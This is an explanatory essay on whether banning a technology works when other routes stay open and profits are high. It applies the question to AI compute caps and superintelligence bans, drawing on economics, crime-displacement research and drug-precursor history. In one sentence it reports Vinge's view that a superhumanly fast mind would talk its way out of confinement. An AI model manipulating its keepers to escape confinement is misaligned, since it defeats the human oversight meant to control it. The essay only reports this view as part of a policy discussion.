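# Does banning a technology work when other research routes stay open and there is money in it?

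## What is the argument that a ban must close every route?

Governments have outlawed drugs, weapons, medical procedures and whole lines of research, and a familiar objection to such laws is that people who want the forbidden thing will find another way to get it. Applied to technology, the objection is that engineers can often reach the same result by another method, borrow it from a neighbouring field, or do the work in another country, and that somebody will if the result is worth enough money. On this view, a ban is pointless unless it closes every route at once. The argument is older than modern AI, but it matters a great deal now because of proposals to cap AI training or forbid superintelligence, including bills that legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced in September 2026.

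Suppose a law forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A laboratory that had planned a model well above the limit drops the plan and has its researchers work on better algorithms. Two years later, it trains an equally capable model within the limit, so the ability that worried the legislators exists even though the laboratory has obeyed the law.

Training is the stage at which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions and multiplications). Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute that developers need for a given level of performance. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, so a program that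 can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Each of the 2026 bills has its own definition of the term.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The capability has several routes. A route is one way of reaching it: a method, an input, a field of research or a place to work.
2. The ban closes some of the routes and leaves others open, which makes it a partial ban.
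3. The prize is large enough to pay for the open routes, even if they are slower or dearer.
4. So somebody takes an open route, and the capability arrives anyway.

Nearly everyone would agree that most capabilities can be reached by several routes, and that most laws leave some of them open. Some of these open routes run through adjacent fields, meaning lawful fields whose results also bring the banned capability closer. For example, a cheaper way to train models that read X-rays may well make other models cheaper to train too.

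People mainly disagree about the money and about an assumption that the argument needs but its users seldom state, which is that the open routes work without anything the ban has taken away. If researchers can only find better algorithms by testing them in very large training runs, a cap on large runs also slows work on algorithms, and the laboratory in the example has a much harder time. The assumption also fails when several routes depend on a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make, because a regulator who restricts that input can slow all of those routes at once.

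The conclusion also has a strong and a weak form, and people switch between them without noticing. In the strong form, a partial ban achieves nothing, because all the suppressed work reappears more or less immediately by another route, in another product or in another place. The share that reappears is called displacement. In the weak form, the ban only delays the capability or diverts the work.

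The strong form of the argument looks hard to defend as a general rule. If the open route were as quick and cheap as the closed one, plenty of people would already have been using it. Pushing the rest onto it usually makes their work slower, more expensive or lower in quality.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model with some capability needs *R* times the legal computing limit today, and algorithmic progress divides that requirement by *g* every year. The laboratory gets under the limit after log *R* / log *g* years. With *R* = 10 and *g* = 3, that takes about 2.1 years. If the cap also slows research on algorithms, so that *g* is 1.7, it takes about 4.3 years. If legislators lower the limit as fast as the algorithms improve, the laboratory never gets under it, though the limit will eventually cover computers that ordinary researchers own. In this simple model, whether and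 when the capability arrives depends on how much the ban slows algorithmic research and whether legislators keep lowering the limit.

How much one open route counts against a ban depends on whether the ban aims to prevent a capability permanently, delay it, or reduce the amount of it in the world. An open route is a serious objection to a plan for permanent prevention, but a weak one to a plan to buy time. A four-year delay fails as permanent prevention, but it may be enough for someone who needed four years to work out how to control the technology. Reducing the amount makes sense when the harm grows with the number of cases. If a third of the banned activity reappears elsewhere, two thirds of it is still gone. Reduction makes much less sense when a single case does all the damage, which is how the people most afraid of superintelligence see the danger.

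### From Drexler to Bostrom

K. Eric Drexler made an early version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to nanotechnology (building devices on the scale of individual atoms). Drexler considered whether societies that feared the research could suppress it. He thought a country that suppressed it at home would leave the lead to others, and he doubted that governments could enforce a worldwide agreement. He preferred developing the technology with safeguards.

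In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the same problem for machines that outthink people, and was more pessimistic than Drexler. He did not believe Drexler's safeguards would work, because he thought a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out of confinement. On laws, he argued that every advance in automation brings so great an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

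That claim is about rival countries and companies. Strictly, it conflicts with the idea that a ban changes nothing, since a ban would change who gets there first, which Vinge plainly thought mattered. He also made a separate argument about rival methods. He listed four means to superhuman intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that building up from people, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building a mind from scratch. His examples of it included software for group work, chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, network access away from a desk, and the Internet. Most of the developers did not recognise their work as a step towards superhuman intelligence, and closing that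 route in 1993 would have required outlawing office software.

Vinge's paper also gives a good reason to doubt that his four routes were separate. He noted that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, and he allowed that the event might never happen if hardware stopped improving. Anyone who controlled the hardware would therefore have controlled three routes at once. Vinge did not pursue the thought, presumably because he saw no way for anyone to gain that control.

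The exchange that made the subject famous began in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetically engineered germs, tiny self-copying machines and intelligent robots, and he did not think that shields against them would work. He saw only one realistic alternative, which was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He called this relinquishment and cited arms control as a precedent.

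In *Promise + Peril*, Ray Kurzweil (2000), an inventor and writer on the future, replied that he shared the fears, some of which he had brought to Joy's attention, but objected to the scale of the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller parts, pursued by a great many projects with different goals, so there is no central effort to shut down. Giving up the field would mean giving up treatments for cancer along with the self-copying machines. Competition also makes it, in his view, an "economic imperative" to carry on. If governments did force broad fields to stop, he warned, the work would go underground, and only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

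So far Kurzweil's argument is the one in the numbered list, with the added claim that a ban makes matters worse. But he then supported a partial ban. He wrote that he and Joy differed on the "granularity" of relinquishment. He backed a proposed guideline of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, under which nanotechnologists would give up making physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design by Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, in which the machines can copy themselves only with codes from a secure central server.

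A narrow ban can hold where a broad one fails, probably because it takes so little away from people who are motivated by money. A manufacturer who wants to build things with self-copying machines can use the kind that needs a server, and has no particular use for the kind that can reproduce in the wild. Leaving the safer route open helps the ban, because it meets the same demand without the harm the ban is meant to prevent. This does not stop a terrorist, who wants the harm itself. But the fact that some routes are still open is not an objection to a ban until we know what those routes lead to.

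The writer Max More was harsher on Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* he asked how anyone could stop all companies, all governments and all hidden groups from working on these technologies, when the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a fantasy and wrote that coercive enforcement would turn it into a nightmare. This extends the argument from the failure of partial bans to the danger of total ones, which need a degree of surveillance that nobody should want. But More granted that Kurzweil's fine-grained version could reduce the dangers. He measured Joy's proposal against permanent, universal prevention and Kurzweil's against a more modest aim, which helps explain why Kurzweil's came out better.

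The philosopher Nick Bostrom covered the routes much more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a general-audience article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that nobody knows which will get there first. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an illustrated reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, lists the book's five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a particular brain), biological enhancement of human thinking, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

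Of these routes, only AI and brain emulation lead to superintelligence in the full sense. Biological enhancement might give a weak form of it, but like networks and organisations, it matters mainly because it could speed up work on the other two. Bostrom thought brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to get there. Surgery on healthy brains is risky, and a computer outside the skull can provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. The eye already takes in nearly 10 million bits per second, and more input would hardly make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain were upgraded to match. A device that did that would be an AI, so a ban that closed the AI route would close most of the interface route too.

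Bostrom also gave the most general version of the idea that a capability will arrive, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This claim is weaker than it looks, because it is conditional and gives no date. Somebody can accept it and still think that a ban that delays a technology by thirty years is well worth having. Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if timing and order were fixed. He also noticed that scientists who call it futile to cut a field's funding, because others will do the work regardless, rarely say the same about increasing it.

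### Technologies that people gave up

A smaller group of writers has looked for cases where the capability did not arrive. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, Maas (2022) collected technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, many of which had seemed inevitable. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust". Treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early internet-like network, and Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years.

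More's remark about nuclear weapons and Maas's count concern the same history. Control failed if the test is whether anyone else got the bomb after the first countries had it, but considerably fewer did than people expected.

Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI, also explained why abandoned technologies are often overlooked. People remember dangerous weapons that were built better than those that were only planned. When they do come across an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. That is sometimes right, but in a few of his cases states seem to have held back because of concern about the risks, a treaty, international standing or public pressure.

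The survey seriously weakens Vinge's claim that if the thing can happen, it will, but it is less clear how much it weakens the argument about routes and money. Several of its cases involve no ban. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it, and electric cars lost out to petrol cars partly because buyers found petrol cars more manly. Many of the other cases are weapons, whose only customer is a government, so when it loses interest no private market pays for another route. The closest case to commerce is the mechanised sawmill, which English inventors and investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned it. There was money in sawing wood, but investors have to be able to collect their returns, and the mere belief in a ban was enough to deter them. It would take a wider set of cases to show whether this is typical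 of profitable technologies.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence. An accompanying question-and-answer page, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, addresses the argument in two other ways. First, it treats AI chips as a chokepoint. Governments would have to make sure that nobody used the chips to develop more capable AI, while existing chatbots, self-driving cars and supervised medical AI could continue. The page also lists things that the United States has slowed down by regulation, from nuclear power and new drugs to housing, generally to its own detriment in Yudkowsky and Soares's opinion. Those examples show that a state can hold back visible, law-abiding businesses on its own territory, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stop a laboratory that moves abroad or finds a method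 the rules do not mention.

The other objection is that if superintelligence kills everyone, including whoever builds it, there is no prize to win. On this view, people who say that the race cannot stop have failed to take this in. This is a fair objection to the third step of the argument, which depends on what developers *expect* to gain. But developers can move towards superintelligence without aiming at it, because they can sell each better model along the way. Maas listed features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past, including long development paths with an uncertain payoff and no profitable use in between, ownership of the technology by a single strong institution, and public aversion. He judged all three to be weaker or missing in the case of AI.

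## When does closing one route stop an activity, and when does it only raise the price?

Whether people continue an activity after a ban depends on how much the remaining routes cost and how much they stand to gain. Suppose a company can make a product by three processes, which cost 20, 50 and 90. The company uses the cheapest one available and continues as long as it costs less than *V*, the product's value to the company.

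A ban usually leaves a process possible but adds an expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. If inspectors catch three in ten offenders and the fine is 200, breaking the law costs an extra 60 on average. The table shows two companies under increasingly wide bans, one with a prize of 100 and the other with a prize of 40.

| Banned processes | Cost: cheap | Cost: middling | Cost: dear | Company with *V* = 100 | Company with *V* = 40 |
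|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 90 | Uses the cheap process | Uses the cheap process |
| Cheap | 80 | 50 | 90 | Switches to the middling process | Stops |
| Cheap and middling | 80 | 110 | 90 | Uses the cheap process illegally | Stops |
| All three | 80 | 110 | 150 | Uses the cheap process illegally | Stops |

Banning only the cheap process stops the company with a prize of 40, even though the other two processes remain lawful. The company with a prize of 100 switches to the middling process. Banning all three doesn't stop that company either. It goes back to the cheap process and breaks the law, because doing so costs 80, which is still less than its prize.

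To stop a company entirely, legislators have to raise the cost of every process to at least the value of the prize, *V*. If the prize is 100, that takes expected penalties of 80 on the cheap process, 50 on the mid-priced one and 10 on the expensive one. Any process that already costs more than the prize can stay legal. Extending the ban from two processes to all three has no effect in this example, because the expensive process already cost more than breaking the law. Stiffer enforcement would achieve more, since an expected penalty just above 80 ends production when all three processes are banned.

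Real industries contain many companies with different prizes. If a hundred companies have prizes spread evenly between 0 and 100, the eighty whose prizes exceed the cheap process's cost of 20 produce before the ban. Banning that process stops the thirty whose prizes are below the middling process's cost of 50, and the other fifty switch to the middling process. Displacement is 50 out of 80, or about 63%. Most bans on profitable activities probably work this way, stopping some companies and only raising costs for the rest.

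### When buyers keep buying

So far the prize has stayed fixed, but in a market it usually doesn't. When some sellers leave, the price tends to rise, and the business becomes worth more to those who stay. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out the consequences for drugs. They put the expected cost of supplying one unit at

*u* = (*c* + *a* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*)

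where *c* is the cost of producing it legally, *a* is what the supplier spends on avoiding the police, *p* is the chance of capture and *F* is the penalty. The division by 1 − *p* is there because police confiscate the goods, so the units that get through have to pay for the ones that don't. With a legal cost of 20, avoidance spending of 10, a 20% chance of capture and a penalty of 100, a unit costs 62.5. Adding only the expected penalty to the legal cost, as in the table above, would give 40.

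A ban can be expensive for the people who break it even if the police seldom catch them. Besides paying for hiding places, illegal suppliers often use less efficient ways of producing and transporting goods because these are harder for the police to watch. They also can't ask a court to enforce a contract.

In a competitive market, buyers pay this cost. How much they cut back depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity they buy for each 1% rise in price. Demand is inelastic when this figure is between 0 and −1, meaning that the quantity falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. For illegal drugs, Becker and colleagues put the middle of the published estimates at about −0.5, though they warned that the data are scarce and the estimates vary a lot. Users of addictive goods also respond more to price changes in the long run than in the short run.

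If the elasticity is −0.5 at every price, a 50% price rise cuts the quantity by 18% but raises total spending by 22%, because buyers pay 50% more for each remaining unit. At an elasticity of −2, the same price rise cuts the quantity by 56% and spending by a third.

On average, suppliers in this model earn only enough to cover their costs, so when spending on drugs rises, more resources go into making, hiding and moving them and into bearing the penalties. Suppliers who escape capture do better than they did before the crackdown. This is probably the best economic argument for pessimism about partial bans, because it suggests that a ban can increase the money available for evading it. The model doesn't include inventors, but some of the extra money could well pay for new routes.

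A ban also changes who is in the business. When the United States prohibited alcohol, most of the legal brewers and distillers left, and companies that were better at dodging or bribing the police and courts replaced them. Becker and colleagues presume that the newcomers would have had higher costs in a legal market, since otherwise they would already have dominated it. Kurzweil's warning that a ban would leave the expertise with the least responsible people fits this history fairly well, although alcohol is much easier to make than most of what he worried about.

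Becker and colleagues concluded that enforcement against drugs is hard to justify. With an elasticity of demand of about −0.5, enforcement is worth its cost only if drug use harms others more than twice as much as it benefits users. They preferred to legalise drugs and tax them. The government can set the tax so that legal supply costs slightly less than illegal supply does under enforcement, so nobody has a reason to go underground. In their model, such a tax could reduce consumption by more than the best-run ban. This assumes that legalisation wouldn't increase demand, and they said the evidence on that is unclear.

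Their reasoning applies only partly to technology. A tax lets some of the activity continue, which is no use if one instance is a catastrophe, and a technology that might kill everyone easily meets the test of doing twice as much harm as good. They would have the police concentrate on the small, young and weak suppliers who barely cover their costs, because driving those out raises the price, while pursuing the most efficient suppliers mostly reduces their profits. Someone who fears the first success at a dangerous technology would instead have to pursue the strongest laboratory, because it is the most likely to succeed first.

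Demand for a technology may also be more elastic than demand for heroin. Buyers who can get what they want from a harmless substitute will drop the banned product after a small price rise. A ban then reduces total spending on the product as well as the quantity sold, which leaves less money for getting round the ban.

### How much time a ban buys

Unlike drug makers, who already know how to make drugs, researchers don't know which of their approaches will work. Banning one therefore changes how long everyone waits for a success.

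Suppose three lines of research lead to the same discovery. The most promising succeeds at a rate of 0.10 a year, the second at 0.04 and the third at 0.01. If these rates are constant and the lines are independent, the combined rate is 0.15 a year, and the average wait for a first success is 1/0.15, or 6.7 years. Closing the most promising line reduces the combined rate to 0.05 and lengthens the average wait to 20 years.

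However, the favourite's researchers still need work. If they join the runner-up and double its rate to 0.08, the combined rate is 0.09 and the average wait is 11.1 years. The ban then adds 4.4 years to the wait instead of 13.3, so displacement removes two thirds of the delay. To cancel the whole delay, the newcomers would have to raise the runner-up's rate to 0.14, which is 3.5 times its original level.

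An average wait can be falsely reassuring, because a success may come much sooner. In this example, the chance of a success within ten years is 78% without the ban, 39% if the researchers leave the field, and 59% if they move to the next-best route. Someone who needs ten years to prepare would much prefer 59% to 78%, but would still be rash to count on having that long.

Researchers who move from a closed route to an open one add less if the open one is already crowded. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), a working paper inspired by the debate over AI, models two competing research paths for a broadly useful technology. A fixed number of scientists choose between the paths, and each extra scientist on a path adds less to its chance of success than the one before. On that assumption, doubling the chance of success of the path left open would take more than twice as many scientists.

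But Gans also found that too many scientists choose whichever path is ahead. They compare the average reward on each path and ignore that their leaving hurts the lagging path more than their arrival helps the leading one. If real laboratories behave like this, the first few researchers whom a ban pushes off the leading path will be unusually productive on the lagging one, and the delay will be shorter than we would estimate from the old success rates.

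Gans then compared ways of regulating a research path after people have used the technology and found it harmful. In the model, if the regulator bans research on that path, every scientist moves to the other one, which is risky because nobody yet knows whether it is safe. Research stops only if both paths have proved harmful and the regulator has banned both. This result matches the strong form of the argument against partial bans, that all the banned research moves elsewhere, but it depends on the assumption that there is a fixed number of scientists with only two paths to work on. Real scientists can retrain, retire or leave research for other work.

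A ban on research did even worse in this model than a ban on use. Both send scientists to the other path, but a ban on research lets companies keep using the existing harmful technology. Gans ranked a tax equal to the harm at least as high as a ban on use, and legal liability for damage at least as high as the tax. With a tax or liability, companies can still adopt an improved version whose benefits outweigh its harm.

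This ranking depends on the harm being moderate. Gans acknowledged that the case for prohibition becomes stronger if the harm outweighs the benefits of even the best version. Liability also works badly against very large harms, because nobody can collect more from a company than it has, and the worst accidents people fear from superintelligence would leave no one alive to bring a claim.

### Routes that share an input

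The routes are often not separate, although all of these calculations assume they are. In those cases, counting the routes overstates how much a regulator has to do.

The steps towards a capability can be drawn as lines on a map that starts at what people can do today and ends at the capability. A route is any unbroken path between the two. A cut is a set of lines whose removal leaves no path open, and the minimum cut is the smallest such set. If three routes share no steps, the minimum cut is three. If two of them need the same input, such as a catalyst, the regulator can stop all three by closing off the catalyst and the remaining route, so the minimum cut is two.

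Mathematicians have proved that the smallest number of steps that must be closed to block every route on such a map equals the largest number of routes that have no step in common. On a map of Vinge's four routes, closing two steps, computer hardware and biological brain improvement, would have been enough.

Some steps are also harder to close than others, so closing the fewest steps may not be the cheapest way to stop an activity. Suppose policing costs 3 for each of the two routes that use the catalyst and 5 for the remaining route, or 11 in total. If controlling the catalyst costs 4, the regulator can control it and police the remaining route for 9. But if the catalyst has thousands of legitimate users and controlling it costs 8, the total is 13, and policing each route is cheaper. A chokepoint therefore works best if it has few legitimate users. Nearly every modern technology needs electricity,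 but nobody proposes to control electricity to stop one of them, because it has too many other users.

The map has two serious limitations. It shows every closed step as impassable, when in practice people will pay to get through. It also includes only the routes the regulator knows about.

Even a well-guarded chokepoint may matter little if producers can get by with less of the input. Economists measure how easily producers can substitute one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other and producers change the ratio by 2%, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of 0 means that the inputs work only in a fixed ratio, such as two wheels for each bicycle frame.

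An elasticity of 1 is an important threshold. Suppose a regulator halves the supply of one of two inputs that contribute equally at first. Under the formula economists usually use, the producer can maintain output with 67% more of the other input if the elasticity is 2, or with twice as much if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of the other input is enough.

If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, a shortage of one limits output, however much producers spend on the other. If it is above 1, they can do without one input if they have enough of the other. For a limit on AI training, the relevant elasticity is between computing power and researchers' work. It may change, since a shortage gives people a reason to invent ways to use less of the scarce input.

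### Measuring displacement

This arithmetic doesn't measure how much displacement happens in practice. Criminologists have looked for displacement for decades, because people have long objected that local policing just moves criminals round the corner.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a simple measure, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares crime in a target area (A), a neighbouring area to which crime might move (B) and a comparison area (C), before the measure (0) and after it (1):

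WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

When crime in the target area has fallen relative to the comparison area, a negative value indicates displacement, and a value below −1 means that the neighbouring area has lost more than the target area gained. A positive value means that crime also fell in the neighbouring area, a spillover that criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

Suppose that burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 60 next door, while the comparison area stays at 100. The displacement quotient is 0.1 / −0.4, or −0.25, so a quarter of the reduction has reappeared next door. Now suppose that those counts are the same but burglaries in the comparison area fall from 100 to 80. The quotient becomes −1, so the crime-prevention measure has achieved nothing overall. An estimate of displacement therefore depends heavily on what would have happened anyway,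 and it is hard to think of a suitable comparison for a worldwide field of research.

*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) applied the measure to five rebuilt housing projects. Results fairly consistently showed spillover benefits in Washington, D.C., but were mixed in Milwaukee, with some displacement. Cahill looked at rings of up to 2,000 feet around the sites. Washington's housing authority had scattered the former residents across the city, and she had no data on where they went, so she could not test whether any crime moved with them. She also noted that the quotient is meant to detect displacement, not to measure its absolute size.

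The broadest evidence comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding in particular situations. It found that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was usually smaller than the gain from the measure. The evaluations contained 572 checks for side effects, of which 26% found displacement and 27% found spillover benefits, according to figures reproduced in a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

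The 26% is the share of checks in which the reviewers saw evidence consistent with any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the figures as only a general guide. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime in another place. Only 49 looked for the same crime by another method, which is the closest parallel to a laboratory that changes its technique, and 22% of those found it. Some displacement also goes undetected, for example when offenders turn to internet fraud or move to a district whose records the evaluators can't get.

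A much larger experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found modest effects on the treated streets and signs that crime, especially property crime, had moved nearby. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2%.

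In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) estimated that, across the treated and nearby streets, property crimes rose by 990 over the eight months while violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggested that a thief still wants money and may steal on another street, while someone about to start a fight may calm down. They cited similar results, including Melissa Dell's finding that Mexican drug trafficking moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased, and an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads to avoid checkpoints. They also thought that many earlier studies were too small to detect spillovers reliably.

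That interpretation counts against bans on profitable technology. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing likewise expects career criminals and people who offend for money to look for other opportunities. A company that has spent years and billions on a goal has a very sustained motive, so the average across all kinds of crime probably understates how hard the company would look for another route.

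The outcomes also differ, because each burglary does separate damage, while a discovery needs to happen only once before others can copy it. Most of the crime studies cover fairly short periods and small areas, but scientists may take years to retrain and can join a laboratory on another continent.

Research is in some ways easier to suppress than burglary. Researchers need salaries, equipment and colleagues, and most would like to publish under their own names. Their employers are easy to find and take legal advice. Many researchers would presumably be deterred by an expected penalty that a professional smuggler would treat as a business expense. A ban may even have similar spillover benefits, since cautious employers often avoid legal work that is close to what is banned, just as the English sawmill investors were deterred by a legal restriction that did not exist.

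## What happened when drugs were banned one route at a time?

Drug suppliers have operated for decades, on several continents and with a lot of money, so their record is a better guide than the crime experiments to how a profitable business responds when a government closes one of its routes. They usually found another route, though the clearest exception involved a sleeping pill.

### The pill that disappeared

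American doctors began prescribing methaqualone, best known by the brand name Quaalude, in the mid-1960s as a supposedly non-addictive alternative to barbiturates. People soon took it with alcohol for a drunken, sleepy high, sometimes fatally. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson*, a page that accompanies an American television documentary, reports that by 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked methaqualone second only to marijuana in use and estimated that 80 to 90 percent of world production went into the illegal trade. Some of the pills came from legal factories through "stress clinics", which sold prescriptions for about $100. Others were counterfeits from South America or illegal US laboratories.

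Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, tried to stop the counterfeits. He told Frontline in 2005 that the agency had seized seven tons of pills within a few weeks, about as much as American factories legally made in a year. The pills contained real methaqualone, but Colombia didn't produce any, so the Colombian traffickers had to be buying the powder abroad. Shipping papers from the port of Barranquilla led him to Hungary. He took the evidence to the Hungarian government, which agreed within three days to stop exports and recall a shipment that had already reached Switzerland. Haislip then traced the other sources, in West Germany, Austria and China, and dealt with them one by one.

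In the United States, the DEA lowered the legal production quota for Quaaludes every year until it reached zero, according to the drug-history site Points, and Congress banned the drug altogether. By 1984, Quaaludes had almost disappeared from the market.

Haislip was describing his own success, and other things helped. Doctors had already begun to prescribe different sleeping pills because Quaalude had such a bad name, so few patients lost anything when it disappeared. Methaqualone is also harder to make than methamphetamine, which must have kept out many amateurs, though not all. NBC Bay Area's *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case* reports that DEA agents investigating a much later ring found three kilos of the drug, or 6,000 doses, at a Californian laboratory. The ring's wealthy customers paid up to $35 a dose. By comparison, the DEA estimated that there were 20 million pills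 on the street in 1980.

People could still make methaqualone, but its mass market in the United States was gone. A mass market survived in South Africa, where people smoke the drug under the name Mandrax. It is also unclear how many American users switched to another sedative, because a count of Quaaludes doesn't include whatever replaced them.

### The same method, with gaps

Haislip expected to repeat this with methamphetamine, a stimulant that was then mainly a West Coast problem. Its makers relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are precursors, lawful materials that governments control because people need them to make something banned. Only a few large manufacturers could produce these two chemicals. Haislip's office wrote a law, in force from 1989, that required chemical companies to identify their bulk buyers. But both chemicals are also used in ordinary cold and allergy medicines,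 and after the makers of those medicines lobbied against the bill, Haislip agreed to exempt finished tablets, a decision he later called a mistake.

The table shows the main closures that followed and how producers responded.

| Period | What governments restricted | First effect | Where producers turned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1989 | Bulk ephedrine from American suppliers | Shortages on the West Coast; fewer deaths and injuries | Powder from overseas, by way of Mexico |
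| 1994–1996 | Powder from India, the Czech Republic and elsewhere; two large American suppliers | The price tripled and purity collapsed | Pseudoephedrine tablets, later also from Canada |
| 2005–2007 | Shop sales of cold tablets in the United States; both precursors in Mexico | The price per pure gram rose 90% in a year | A different precursor, in Mexican laboratories |

Each closure worked for a while. After 1989, Haislip recalled, ephedrine sold on the street for almost as much as cocaine, and traffickers burgled suppliers to get it. The DEA discovered the next source mostly by luck, when a customs officer in Dallas opened containers on a flight from Switzerland in March 1994 and found 3.4 tonnes of ephedrine bound for Mexico City. Investigators learned that brokers had sent 70 tonnes to Mexico, and the DEA began to persuade the source countries to stop the trade. Traffickers switched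 to tablets. In 1996 Haislip got a regulation on wholesale sales of pseudoephedrine tablets, but Congress suspended it for a year to give legitimate companies time to adapt, and traffickers also used that time to adapt.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured how prices, medical admissions, arrests and drug use among arrestees changed after one of these closures. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors that methamphetamine makers used nationally. Before then, prices and purity in California had been stable and use had been rising steadily, so an abrupt change was probably due to the shutdown. The price rose from about $30 to $100 a gram, and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%.

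The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took longer, but were nearly back to their earlier levels within eighteen months. Closing more than half of the supply was probably the largest shock to any illegal drug market in the country until then, and it brought about a year and a half of partial relief.

The inelastic demand that Becker and colleagues described may help explain the quick recovery. If the quantity sold fell by half while the price tripled, buyers briefly spent 50% more in total, and the money went to whoever still had ingredients. The campaign against overseas powder, which was stopping large shipments around the same time, may also have caused part of the fall in use.

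Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, although users were buying less methamphetamine. By contrast, *Oregonian* reporter Steve Suo had concluded that crime and addiction fell together when the authorities interrupted the flow of chemicals in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99, as he wrote in a summary of his investigation in Correctional News, *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Dobkin and Nicosia's finding on crime is probably more reliable, because they tested for a change around a known date.

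The third round of restrictions began in Mexico in 2005. The following year, an American federal law limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, which nearly wiped out small domestic laboratories in some places. One official told the Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2011) that police had once been called to about a lab a day, compared with six in all of 2010. The Justice Department reported that the price per pure gram of methamphetamine rose from about $150 to $284 during 2007. But its *Drug Availability in the United States* shows prices falling and purity rising from 2008, as supplies recovered.

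Mexican producers had changed to a method that starts from a different precursor. The drug it produced was weaker at first, and *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examines how these less potent types spread in the United States after the Mexican controls. Producers then got better at the method. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation among people injecting* reports that by 2010 most methamphetamine in the United States came from variants of it that let producers make a purer drug on a larger scale. The number of seized samples rose by a further 75% between 2014 and 2019.

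This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a technology by banning the best-known way to make it. While ephedrine was easy to get, producers had little reason to improve the alternative. Once they had to depend on it, they improved it, and the market grew larger than before. The controls didn't cause all of that growth, because demand also rose for other reasons, but they clearly failed to prevent it.

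Controls on precursors may also change who runs the drug trade, much as alcohol Prohibition did. The Czech methamphetamine market consisted mostly of small producers. After the government regulated precursors, organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* concluded that regulation doesn't necessarily reduce either the drug market or the number of non-fatal poisonings.

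### Why the two campaigns ended differently

What the factories made matters more than how many there were in explaining why one campaign succeeded, since both drugs depended on only a few. Methaqualone factories made the drug itself, which by then had few legitimate users, so governments could ask them to stop. The other factories made an ingredient that millions of people took for colds. Governments could only ask those factories to check their customers, so the ingredient could still leak out through any wholesaler, pharmacy or neighbouring country.

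Methamphetamine producers also had a practical method that needed neither controlled ingredient. The DEA had less attention to spare because cocaine took up most of its resources. According to Suo's investigation, the agency spent $20 million a year tracking ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, compared with $700 million for destroying coca plants in South America.

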